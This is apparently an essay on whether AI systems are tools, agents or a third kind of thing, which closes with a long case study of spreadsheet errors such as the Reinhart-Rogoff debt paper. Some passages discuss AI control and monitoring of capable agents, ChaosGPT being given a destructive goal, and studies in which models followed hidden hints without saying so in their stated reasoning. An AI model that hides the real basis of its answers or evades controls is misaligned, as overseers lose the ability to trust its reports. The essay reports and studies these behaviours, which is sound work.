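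On this account, the opacity of AI systems strengthens the case for treating them as agents. Someone who can read a spreadsheet's formulas can predict its output without attributing goals to it. Nobody can read a language model's weights in that way, so assuming that a coding agent is trying to make the tests pass may be the best available way to predict what it will do next. Goals are poor predictors of some failures, though. When an assistant answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another, its goal doesn't seem to have changed, and knowing how its developers trained it may explain more.

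Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as either an alternative to Dennett's or an elaboration of it. They object to one mathematical version of his idea, which counts a system as an agent if assuming a goal allows a shorter description of its behaviour. When a system has only two possible actions, the description is already about as short as it can be, so assuming a goal can hardly shorten it. The method also relies only on what a system actually does, so it can count lucky accidents as agency.

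Dennett's account helps overseers anticipate a system's behaviour in familiar conditions. The counterfactual test measures whether the system will behave differently when conditions change, as they do when overseers add a new safeguard.

### Keeping AI a tool by design

Drexler (2019) takes these arguments seriously but does not conclude that advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services in which "agency is optional". His main example is a translation system, which might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but whose task ends once it has turned one text into another. Planning beyond that task or protecting itself would not help it do this. Drexler uses the example to answer the argument that capable systems will tend to seek power. He argues that intermediate goals such as self-preservation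 follow from open-ended goals about the future, and that intelligence can serve narrow goals equally well.

Drexler also separates development from use. Developers can collect data from many copies of a product, train an improved version centrally, and test it before release, so the product never has to learn or rewrite itself. AI can speed up each stage without any single system improving itself. He disagrees with Gwern about markets too, arguing that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

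But the services he describes include building task-oriented agents, and he accepts that these services could help people build dangerous ones. He also calls it persuasive that mind-like superintelligence is an "attractor", a kind of design that developers may move towards on purpose or by accident, though he doubts that most designs are close enough to be drawn in. He presents the services model as a description of current practice and also recommends keeping to it, which would be unnecessary advice if AI systems could only be tools.

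Bengio and colleagues are less optimistic about current practice. They say that agency comes in degrees and depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning the range of actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent without having goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

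Even forecasts can affect the world, since a published election forecast may change how people vote. The group therefore suggests having the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no influence. They would also give it a training objective that does not depend on its effects on the real world. Besides helping scientists, such a system could check other AI systems. An agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and software would block the action if the risk was too high.

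The Scientist AI is a research plan, and its acknowledged weakness is that people could turn such a system into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out its answer and report what happened, much as ordinary software turns a language model into an agent. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for security measures and laws as well as technical safeguards. If a harmless question-answering system becomes an agent only when somebody connects its answers to actions, investigators can ask who made the connection and why, which makes it somewhat easier to assign responsibility.

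### Replies to the normal-technology essay

If keeping AI a tool is a choice, the outcome depends on who makes it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be cautious, and cite the slow spread of complex models in hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to them by a group that expects very rapid progress, argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were careful about sepsis software, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without any decision by their institutions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan is using a tool in Karnofsky's sense, so this is evidence of fast adoption rather than of agency. But it suggests that a hospital's purchasing committee may not be the check on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

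Another reply, the 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, challenges their claim that a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before people trust it with important ones. Its examples include the US armed forces' widespread use of AI, and people who let AI answer their emails and texts without looking at them. It also cites ChaosGPT, a bot that an anonymous developer instructed in 2023 to destroy humanity. The bot posted hostile messages and did essentially no harm, but the case shows that a user can give an AI a dangerous goal even if training did not. The essay is less convincing when it denies that deception is "a mere engineering problem". It says the problem may have no solution, but offers little reason beyond the growing complexity of the models.

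The AI Futures Project objects most strongly to the idea that control can work without alignment. It agrees that controls such as auditing and monitoring are valuable, and that they might suffice indefinitely if AI stayed weak and "unagentic". Ordinary cybersecurity, however, relies on assumptions that a capable agent could violate. A company can assume that its spam filter isn't helping fraudsters. An intelligence agency can't assume that its staff are loyal, so it tries to find out, as well as restricting their access. The group thinks that overseeing very capable AI will be more like running the agency.

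Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that intelligence agencies also restrict what each employee knows because vetting sometimes fails, and that nobody has a dependable way to vet an AI system. That is a good reason to keep the controls, but it doesn't show that they would work on a system much more capable than the people who designed the controls. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected such a system to arrive within two to ten years, through AI systems that improve AI.

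## The case that AI is neither instrument nor expert

People who rely on a thermometer or a doctor accept an answer they haven't worked out themselves, but they would defend the two kinds of reliance differently. A nurse could explain how the thermometer works or who calibrated it. A patient could say that the doctor has reasons for the diagnosis, which another doctor could examine. According to the third-category view, neither defence works for a trained neural network. Duede argued this in detail in 2022, with scientific research in mind.

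Duede asks what justifies scientists in relying on networks, though he doesn't think they are wrong to do so. He sets aside cases in which opacity does no harm. A network that picks out galaxies in photographs saves astronomers time, and they can check its results by eye. The problem arises when scientists treat a network's output as a finding and have no other way to confirm it.

### Track records

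Duede argues that past correct answers, the simplest defence of a neural network, are not enough to justify relying on it. The record of neural networks in general doesn't help, because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train one, and a scientist wants to know whether one particular network is reliable anyway. A good score on data held back from training is also insufficient, because networks with equal scores can behave differently in use, and the test doesn't show which of them the engineers have.

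Duede adds that extreme cases are common in some domains. If half of all cases lie within one unit of the middle, a normal distribution (the bell curve) puts about one case in 65 billion more than ten units out. A Cauchy distribution, one of the "fat-tailed" distributions Duede mentions, puts about one in 16 there. A test set from such a domain may contain many extreme cases and still miss the kinds that turn up later.

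But fat tails alone don't invalidate a measured failure rate. The rule of three holds for any distribution, provided that the test cases and the later cases are drawn independently from the same source. Fat tails matter more when one error can be far larger than the rest, as in forecasts of flood damage, because a test may put an upper limit on how often the network errs but not on how large its errors are. The stronger part of Duede's argument is that equally accurate networks can behave differently when conditions change.

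Some philosophers argue that the best explanation for the successful predictions of scientific theories is that the theories are approximately true. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* extends this argument to systems such as AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein structures, and concludes that these systems may accurately represent important features of the world. That may be right, but a scientist also needs to know where the representation stops being accurate. If two networks agree on every test protein but disagree about a new one, at least one of them is wrong about the new protein.

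### Geiger counters and simulations

Scientists rarely trust an instrument on its track record alone. Duede divides instruments into two kinds by what makes them reliable. *Physically mediated* instruments depend on a causal process in the world. A Geiger counter, for example, holds a gas in an electric field. When ionising radiation passes through the gas, it frees an electron, which frees others, and the cascade produces a charge the device can detect. If the voltage is high enough, the cascade happens whatever the user believes about physics.

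People can use such instruments without understanding the theory behind them. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody could yet adequately explain refraction, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. They could find out by experiment when the instrument worked, and within those limits the physical process stayed the same.

A network also runs on physical hardware, but the physics of a chip ensures only that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. Someone with enough time could do the same arithmetic on paper and get the same answer. Whether that answer is true of a patient's mole depends on the function the network learned, and no law of nature guarantees that the function is right.

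Establishing an instrument's limits by experiment, as Galileo did, is harder for a neural network, even one with frozen weights that is as constant as mercury. Mercury also expands smoothly, whereas a learned function can change abruptly where nobody expects it. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) gives the example of a small, brightly coloured patch that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. When they put it in a scene, the classifiers identified the picture as a toaster, whatever else was in it. Tests on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this.

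*Theoretically mediated* instruments depend on a procedure that people understand. One example is a program that simulates a double pendulum, in which one pendulum swings from the end of another. No exact formula gives the pendulum's later position, so the program divides time into short steps and approximates the motion in each. Physicists have good grounds for the equations, mathematicians know when the approximation is accurate, and programmers can check that the code carries it out. Duede considers this enough, even though nobody can follow every step of a run.

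A network seems to be an instrument of this kind, since it also carries out a procedure. Engineers can describe that procedure mathematically, as layers that each pass weighted sums to the next. But they don't know what principles the calculation implements, about moles for example, or when those principles apply.

The philosopher Creel describes this gap more precisely in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* by distinguishing three kinds of transparency, each of which can exist without the others.

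| Transparency | What a person knows | What can obscure it | In a large trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (also "functional") | The high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs | Improvised fixes that keep a climate model running but have no basis in theory | Missing: engineers know the training algorithm but not the rule it produced |
| Structural | How the code carries out those rules | The size of the program, or built-in functions that behave unexpectedly | Disputed |
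| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | Cosmic rays that corrupt data on a balloon-borne telescope | Obtainable, if engineers record the input, weights and hardware |

Creel concludes that neural networks lack algorithmic transparency, and she notes that one can trace every neuron's response in a small network. Duede says that networks lack structural transparency as well. He seems to be right about large networks by Creel's definition of it, which requires understanding how the code brings about its result. Engineers can't state the rule that such a network follows, so they can hardly explain how its weights carry it out. Run transparency doesn't solve this problem, since a complete record of one diagnosis would show the numbers behind it but not how the network will diagnose the next patient.

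### Why experts are different

Experts are opaque too, since nobody can follow everything that happens in a mathematician's brain, but Duede argues that reliance on them has a different basis. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof but knows that its author is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed it. These are reasons to think a good proof exists, and they support the theorem only if one does. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote in 1985 that a chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence".

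Duede supposes, for the sake of argument, that a network has reasons for its outputs. The network's opacity still prevents anyone from examining them, so a chain of deference that leads to a network never reaches a person who has the evidence. Saliency maps estimate how strongly different parts of an image affect the output, but these are estimates of how the network would respond to a slightly different image. Duede points out that scientists don't have to estimate how an expert would answer a different question to learn her reasons.

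In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) replies that scientists' stated reasons may not be what led them to their conclusions either, because people rationalise, often without noticing. Koskinen answers that a scientific justification has to be open to public scrutiny, and that it can be sound whatever thoughts led to it. For example, a proof can be valid even if its author guessed the theorem in a dream.

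Koskinen's answer defends experts against the objection, but it also applies to some AI systems. If a language model writes a proof, a mathematician can check it line by line, and the chain of deference ends with the mathematician.

### Trust and responsibility

Koskinen's main argument is about trust. Many philosophers distinguish trust from reliance because someone we trust can betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Scientists on a large project have to trust one another in this sense because they can't repeat all their colleagues' work. They count on each other to be honest and careful and to make acceptable choices, such as how many false alarms to tolerate to miss fewer cancers.

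An instrument fits into this arrangement because the people who understand it can take responsibility for it. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the engineers who do. But nobody fully understands an opaque network. Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it, and that science therefore depends on something no responsible person can vouch for.

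Peters thinks responsibility doesn't require full understanding. If it did, developers would have an excuse for whatever their products did. The parents of a three-year-old don't understand everything that leads to the child's behaviour, but they are commonly liable for damage the child does. Developers can likewise take responsibility for a network by designing, monitoring and controlling it. Koskinen rejected Peters's view in a rejoinder, and Peters defended it again in *Living with Uncertainty*.

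The example of the child supports Peters on who should answer for harm, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe what the child says, which is Duede's concern. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, addresses that concern by appealing to tests. Ortmann argues that scientists using AlphaFold2 need evidence that the network is reliable for their purpose and trustworthy researchers who have evaluated it properly, but don't need anyone who understands what it learned. This is close to computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of reliable results can justify reliance on an opaque program. Ortmann's answer identifies responsible people, but they can vouch only for the tests they ran. A scientist who applies the network to a very unusual protein may go beyond what they checked.

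### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

Language models seem closer to experts than image classifiers do, because they answer in sentences. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) compares asking a friend who the 39th US president was with typing the question into ChatGPT. Both answer "Jimmy Carter", and the person asking may believe both in much the same way. When people form a belief by taking someone's word, philosophers call the source of that belief *testimony*. If chatbots can testify, perhaps we can rely on them as we rely on people; otherwise, their answers may be more like thermometer readings.

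The usual view is that only persons can testify. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) traces this view to the assumptions that a testifier must intend to inform, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible speaker, and must be something one can trust. *AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) argues that to assert something, a speaker must be open to sanctions from those it deals with. The paper argues that language models fail this condition even after developers have tuned them for correctness, but it also discusses people's use of AI to make assertions on their own behalf. On that account, one could say that the airline in the first section used a chatbot to tell the traveller the wrong visa rules.

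The comparison with thermometers is also awkward, because the user of a thermometer has to interpret a scale, whereas a chatbot's answer already states a claim. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine generates and delivers without direct human involvement and that seem to the hearer like a person's. The philosopher Ernest Sosa would see less need for such a category. Freiman and Miller (2020) explain in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* that he treats testimony itself as a form of instrumental knowledge, since hearers depend on a speaker's reliability much as they depend on a gauge's.

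None of these classifications determines how much to believe. A simple model by Iizuka is more helpful. Suppose a chatbot gives a true answer with probability *a*, and its user correctly accepts true answers and rejects false ones with probability *b*. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an answer the user accepts is true is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, 93% of the answers the user accepts are true. If the user is only guessing, and so judges correctly half the time, the figure is 60%, no better than the chatbot alone. Fluent errors could mislead a user into judging correctly only 40% of the time, and then only half of the accepted answers would be true.

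A chatbot of this quality is therefore most dependable for people who already know enough to catch its mistakes, and the traveller asking about visa rules probably doesn't. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that persuasive text makes it easier for users to skip checking.

### Reasons that a model states

Duede was writing about networks that make predictions and classifications. Many language models now write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps may not supply the reasons he said nobody could examine, because a chain of thought can include a good reason that had little to do with the model's answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model arrived at the answer.

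In one common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a misleading hint changed a model's answer but left its stated reasoning almost unchanged, so someone who checked only the reasoning would have missed the cause of the answer.

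Du and colleagues also tested which individual steps in a solution mattered. They gave small Qwen3 models mathematics problems, cut each solution off after every step, and had the model finish it 50 times from each point. A step counted as important if the model reached its original answer much more often after the step than before it. In one geometry solution, two steps looked alike because both raised the possibility of an earlier error. One left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

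The group then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. A model the researchers trained for the job did much better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but still poorly on correct ones.

This measure differs from logical importance, because a step that the model would have written in every continuation scores zero even if the argument depends on it. Results from small models doing mathematics may also not apply to larger models doing other work. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports earlier findings that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Du and colleagues cite evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task.

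What a model says about itself can also have a cause unrelated to whether it is true. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced chatbots' standard denials of consciousness through their training data. The wording was almost absent from the vast body of text used first, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers used later. A model trained on those dialogues would probably produce the denial whether or not it was true.

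How much unfaithfulness matters depends on why someone wants the reasons. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can check the model's proof and ignore how the model found it. Duede's argument doesn't apply there because the mathematician has the evidence. But an airline that wants to know how its refund agent will treat the next customer needs the reasons that actually govern the agent's decisions.

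Suppose the agent says it refused a claim because the claim arrived late. Staff can test this explanation by resubmitting the claim with an earlier date and seeing whether the decision changes. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this kind and suggests training models to do better on it. But staff who run the test are experimenting on the agent, roughly as Duede expects scientists to do with networks, rather than taking its word as they might take a colleague's.

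### If researchers could read the rule

Duede accepts that his conclusion may not last. If researchers could assign meaningful high-level rules to a network's weights, they could assess those rules the way they assess a simulation's procedure, and the network would become an ordinary theoretically mediated instrument. In 2022 he saw no good reason to believe that networks contain such rules, and the methods available then explained only how a network responded to particular inputs.

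Even if interpretability research succeeds in finding the rule a network uses, researchers will still have to judge whether the rule is sound. Suppose they discover that a mole detector relies partly on whether a ruler appears in the photograph, because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. The researchers would understand the network better and have good reason not to use it in a clinic that measures every mole. A more sensible rule would still need support from dermatology, just as the equations in a simulation need support from physics.

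The third category therefore depends on what people currently know about networks, and a particular network could leave it as researchers learn more. Until then, Duede thinks experiments on networks can justify relying on them. He regards this as a new kind of justification because scientists developed these methods to study the world and are now applying them to the systems they study it with. He concedes in a footnote that scientists also calibrate some physical instruments by experiment, but he replies that networks are mathematical functions, not physical instruments. This difference helps explain why an experiment on a network is a weaker guide to untested cases, but a defender of the tool view could reply that networks are simply instruments that need more testing. That defender would still have to say how much testing is enough when no theory shows which cases engineers can safely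 leave untested.

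## Spreadsheet errors and the Reinhart-Rogoff case

Anyone who has a spreadsheet file can read its formulas, so spreadsheets should be among the easiest instruments to check. But people often do not check them, and reading the formulas does not reveal every kind of mistake. The best-documented example comes from a dispute about government debt.

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Reinhart and Rogoff asked whether countries with large public debts grow more slowly. They sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 for each of 20 advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to gross domestic product (GDP). Average growth was between about 3% and 4% a year in the three lower-debt groups and -0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP. The median for that group was higher, at 1.6%, and the paper's opening paragraph gave the median result first.

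Governments were then deciding whether to cut spending after the financial crisis. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was the only evidence about the effect of high debt on growth that Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, cited in his 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, and the European Commission's Olli Rehn also cited the research. Its effect on policy is harder to establish. The economist Daniel Hamermesh told the BBC, in *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon* (2013), that he didn't think it had destroyed jobs, but that it had given politicians an intellectual rationalisation.

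### How a student found the error

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had to choose an economics paper and reproduce its results for a class. He chose Reinhart and Rogoff's paper and repeatedly failed. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted historical data on their website, but not the exact series, years and methods behind the paper. Herndon and his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, assumed that he had made a mistake. After about a month, the professors began to believe that his work was correct.

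In April 2013 Reinhart sent Herndon the working spreadsheet. Pollin (2014) writes in *Response to Charges on HAP replication of Reinhart/Rogoff* that she also told him to publish whatever he found. He could now inspect the formulas and saw that the one for average growth covered rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. The five missing rows held the data for Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

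Readers of the published paper could not have seen this error. The note under its main chart lists all 20 countries and counts 96 observations with debt above 90% of GDP, but the formula used only 71 of them. The paper appeared in a conference issue without the usual refereeing, though peer review might not have caught the error either. The issue's editor, William Johnson, told Business Insider, in *The Famous Reinhart-Rogoff Debt Paper* (2013), that an internal data error is very hard to detect unless somebody replicates the work.

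Someone might have found the error sooner. The economist Dean Baker asked Reinhart for the paper's data in 2010 and received no reply. Rogoff acknowledged this in an addendum to *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* (2013) two years later. He said that Baker's email was insulting, that he and Reinhart had posted a large amount of data, and that the journal did not then require anyone to post data for conference papers.

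### Three causes

Herndon, Ash and Pollin recalculated average growth above the 90% threshold as 2.2%. They attributed almost all of the difference to three causes:

1. The formula left out five countries.
2. Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt.
3. They had averaged each country's high-debt years first and then averaged the countries, so that a country with one such year counted as much as a country with 19.

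A copying error added a little more by changing New Zealand's figure from -7.6% to -7.9% in the summary sheet. Herndon and colleagues calculated the result for every combination of the three main causes.

| Causes present in the calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Formula error | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal country weights | 1.9% |
| Formula error and excluded years | 1.7% |
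| Formula error and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying error | -0.1% |

Correcting only the formula would have changed the result from -0.1% to 0.3%, which still looks like a collapse in growth. Yet many accounts blame the whole result on the formula. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* attributes the -0.1% to "a basic Excel error". In 2024, *It's Harvard time, baby*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, still said that the economists had garbled their analysis by shifting a column.

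How much of the gap each cause explains depends on the order in which they are introduced. The formula error lowers the average by 0.3 points if it comes first, but by 0.5 if the equal weights are already applied. Averaging over all six orders gives about 0.3 points for the formula error, 0.9 for the excluded years and 1.0 for the weights. By this measure, the formula error accounts for roughly a seventh of the gap.

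The excluded years and the weights together distorted the result so much because of New Zealand. It had high debt in 1946, 1947, 1948, 1949 and 1951, and its growth in those years ranged from -9.9% to 11.9%, averaging 2.6%. Excluding the first four years left only 1951. The calculation then gave seven countries equal weight, with averages of 2.9% for Greece, 2.4% for Ireland, 1.0% for Italy, 0.7% for Japan, 2.4% for the United Kingdom, -2.0% for the United States and -7.9% for New Zealand. The mean of these is -0.07%, which rounds to -0.1%. Without New Zealand, the mean is 1.2%.

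Reinhart and Rogoff's own correction supports this diagnosis. Their May 2013 *Errata* kept the equal weights but repaired the formula, which raised the average to 0.3%. It then added two of the missing New Zealand years and replaced that country's growth figures with a series from its historical statistics, which raised the average to 2.0%. With the original growth series, the average rose only to 1.0%, so the choice between two sources for one small country made a bigger difference than repairing the formula.

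### A choice about weights

A calculation with only two countries shows how much the weighting matters. The United Kingdom had 19 high-debt years with average growth of 2.4%. New Zealand, after the exclusions, had one year at -7.6%. If each country counts equally, average growth is

(2.4 - 7.6) / 2 = -2.6%.

If each year counts equally, it is

(19 × 2.4 - 7.6) / 20 = 1.9%.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct. Herndon and colleagues argue that one bad year in New Zealand should not carry as much weight as 19 years in Britain. *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism* defends equal weights, arguing that counting by years would let a few countries with long periods of high debt, such as Greece and Japan, dominate the result. The econometrician James Hamilton also thought it unjustified to call Reinhart and Rogoff's method deeply flawed.

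Reinhart and Rogoff have a point, which Herndon and colleagues acknowledge. Growth in one British year helps predict growth in the next, so 19 related years contain less information than 19 unrelated ones. The correction that the first section applied to related test requests also works here. If the correlation between a country's years is 0.1, Britain's 19 years count as about 6.8 independent years, and the two-country average is 1.1%. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as only 1.9, and the average is -1.0%. A reasonable person could choose a figure in between, but the 2010 paper treated one year as equal to 19 without giving a reason, which is hard to defend.

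The weighting was a human choice about what to measure, and no check of the software would have flagged it. Excel can warn users when a formula leaves out neighbouring numbers, which is the kind of mistake Herndon found, but it can't detect whether an economist wants to measure the experience of a typical country or of a typical year. An auditor who confirmed that every formula did what its author intended would also have approved the weighting.

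### What Reinhart and Rogoff conceded

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error almost at once and called it "a significant lapse on our part". They strongly denied leaving out data selectively, saying they had only just added the early figures for New Zealand and had not yet checked their quality. In a later reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff* (2013), they pointed out that they had also left out Spain in the 1960s, when it had low debt and grew fast, and that including it would have strengthened their case. The errata confirm this, showing that the Spanish data raise average growth in the lowest debt group by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Their critics reply that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained why they kept the American figures for 1946 to 1949, which supported their conclusion, but dropped other figures for the same years, which weakened it.

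They also said they had always preferred the median. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the paper rested entirely on the -0.1%, but the same problems affected the medians. In the 2010 paper, median growth fell from 2.9% to 1.6% when debt passed 90% of GDP. In the corrected version with the new figures for New Zealand, it fell from 2.9% to 2.5%.

Herndon and colleagues also found slower growth above the threshold, at 2.2% compared with 3.2% in the group just below it. Reinhart and Rogoff argue that a one-point gap matters greatly if it lasts for decades. The sudden collapse in growth disappeared after the corrections, but they don't settle whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt.

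The journal did not retract the paper. Retraction Watch, in *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013), noted that retractions are rare in economics. It also printed two corrections to the critics' first draft. One added Belgium, which the critics had accidentally left off their list of countries missing from the formula. Belgium was the only country whose omission affected the published high-debt average, because Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% and Reinhart and Rogoff had already excluded the relevant years for Australia and Canada.

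### How common spreadsheet errors are

People who write about spreadsheets often say that 94% of them contain errors. *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), a review of research, repeats the figure, which comes from the information-systems researcher Raymond Panko. His *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) combined six sets of detailed inspections, covering 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using. Inspectors had found errors in 80 of them.

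That is a small sample, and most of it came from commercial auditing firms, whose clients may have had particular reasons to worry. An earlier table in Panko (2000), *Spreadsheet Errors*, lists audits of 367 spreadsheets, only 24% of which had errors. Most of these came from a 1992 study of 273 spreadsheets that counted only errors large enough to require extra tax payments. Adding that study and another from 1987 to the later 85 spreadsheets lowers the share with errors from 94% to about 30%. Panko has good reason to distrust the older audits, since he thinks their methods would have missed most errors. Still, the 94% figure comes from intensive searches of a few dozen files and is not an estimate for all spreadsheets.

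Error rates per cell are more useful. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 people, an average of 3.9% of cells contained errors, close to programmers' error rate per line of code. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) reports a lower rate for 50 working spreadsheets, between 0.8% and 1.8% of formula cells, depending on the definition of an error. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions whether laboratory results apply to working spreadsheets, and notes that nobody had watched developers in the field closely enough to see them make mistakes.

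Even a low error rate makes a mistake likely when a final figure depends on many cells. If errors occur independently and 0.8% of cells are wrong, the chance of at least one error in 100 cells is 55%. At an error rate of 1.8% it is 84%, and at 3.9% it is 98%. Many business spreadsheets are far larger. Panko cites a collection of 9,120 spreadsheets from the energy company Enron that held more than 20 million formula cells, though many of those would have been copies of one another.

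People are worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, inspectors found 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet on average. In one of these studies, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than one in ten found the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. Two inspectors will tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second helps less than one might expect.

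Most people underestimate how likely they are to make errors. In another experiment, developers typically put their chance of having made an error at 10%, but 86% of them had made one. Panko says that checking whether the results seem reasonable is popular but mostly ineffective, like drinking whiskey for a cold. He recommends that teams inspect spreadsheets cell by cell, as software companies inspect code.

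He also distinguishes slips, such as pointing a formula at the wrong cells, from faulty reasoning and from leaving out something the model needs. The Reinhart-Rogoff formula error was a slip, the easiest kind of error to find. In one experiment, slips made up only 23% of the errors, while 45% were errors of reasoning and 31% were omissions. An inspector can recognise a slip by reading the formula, but has to understand the subject to notice that a model of a construction project leaves out the cost of labour.

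### Gene names and missing COVID-19 cases

Some spreadsheet errors occur without anyone writing a wrong formula. Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date, so the gene symbol SEPT2 becomes "2-Sep" and MARCH1 becomes "1-Mar". Biologists first described the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta used a program to scan the Excel files attached to 3,597 papers with lists of genes, and found conversion errors in 704 papers, about 20%. In 2021, Ziemann and other colleagues published a wider search, which found such errors in 31% of papers.

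Warnings to scientists had evidently not worked. In 2020 the committee that names human genes changed the symbols instead, renaming SEPT2 to SEPTIN2 and MARCH1 to MARCHF1. In 2023, almost 20 years after the first warning, Microsoft added a setting to turn off the conversion. Most of these errors probably did little harm, since a reader who sees "2-Sep" in a list of genes can often guess the original symbol, but a program that matches gene lists automatically will fail to find the gene.

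A spreadsheet's row limit did more serious damage in England. In autumn 2020, Public Health England loaded laboratories' lists of positive COVID-19 tests into Excel templates in an old file format that holds only 65,536 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a template had room for about 1,400 cases, and the process left out the rest. The daily totals omitted 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October. The people who tested positive had received their results, but contact tracers had not received their names and could not promptly warn those they might have infected.

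The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later used this accident to measure how well contact tracing works, because some areas had lost many more cases than others for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. They estimated that properly traced cases led to 63% fewer new infections over the following six weeks than the cases the system initially missed.

### Who found the errors and who answered for them

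The computer did the arithmetic correctly in all of these cases. Reinhart and Rogoff selected the wrong rows and made a disputed choice of weights. Public Health England chose a file format that was too small for its data. The gene names are less clear-cut. Excel worked as Microsoft had designed it, but many users neither wanted nor noticed what it did, so part of the fault lies with Excel's design.

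Finding the errors required access to the underlying files more than unusual skill. Herndon was a student, and once he had the working file, he soon found errors he could not have discovered from the published paper. Ziemann's group could examine thousands of papers because journals had published the spreadsheets with the articles. Outsiders saw only the daily totals of COVID-19 cases, and Public Health England's own staff found that some were missing. Nobody needed to understand how Excel works internally, because comparing the input with the output, or a formula with its author's description, was enough to reveal the mistake.

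The disputed weights were also easy to see in the file, but people who had the same file still disagreed about them. Being able to inspect a calculation helps others find a questionable choice, but it doesn't settle whether the choice was wrong.

It was also clear who had to explain each of the two best-known failures. Reinhart and Rogoff published a correction and publicly defended their other decisions. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, explained the missing cases to Parliament. Responsibility for the gene name errors was more spread out, and many of the affected papers were never corrected. People could work out what had happened each time without treating the spreadsheet as an agent. This fits the tool view of responsibility, but the same failures give little support to the idea that ordinary checks will happen unless someone requires them.

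### AI inside spreadsheets

Some AI systems now write spreadsheet formulas, which then calculate as usual, while others fill cells directly with a language model's answers.

Microsoft's Agent Mode for Excel, introduced in September 2025, can build a workbook from a request in ordinary language. Microsoft reported that it completed 57.2% of the tasks in SpreadsheetBench, a test built from questions posted on Excel forums. People scored 71.3%. Models have improved quickly since then, so this figure describes an early product and not what AI systems could do by late 2026. It also cannot be compared directly with Panko's error rates, because a task may involve many cells and counts as a failure if the final result is wrong.

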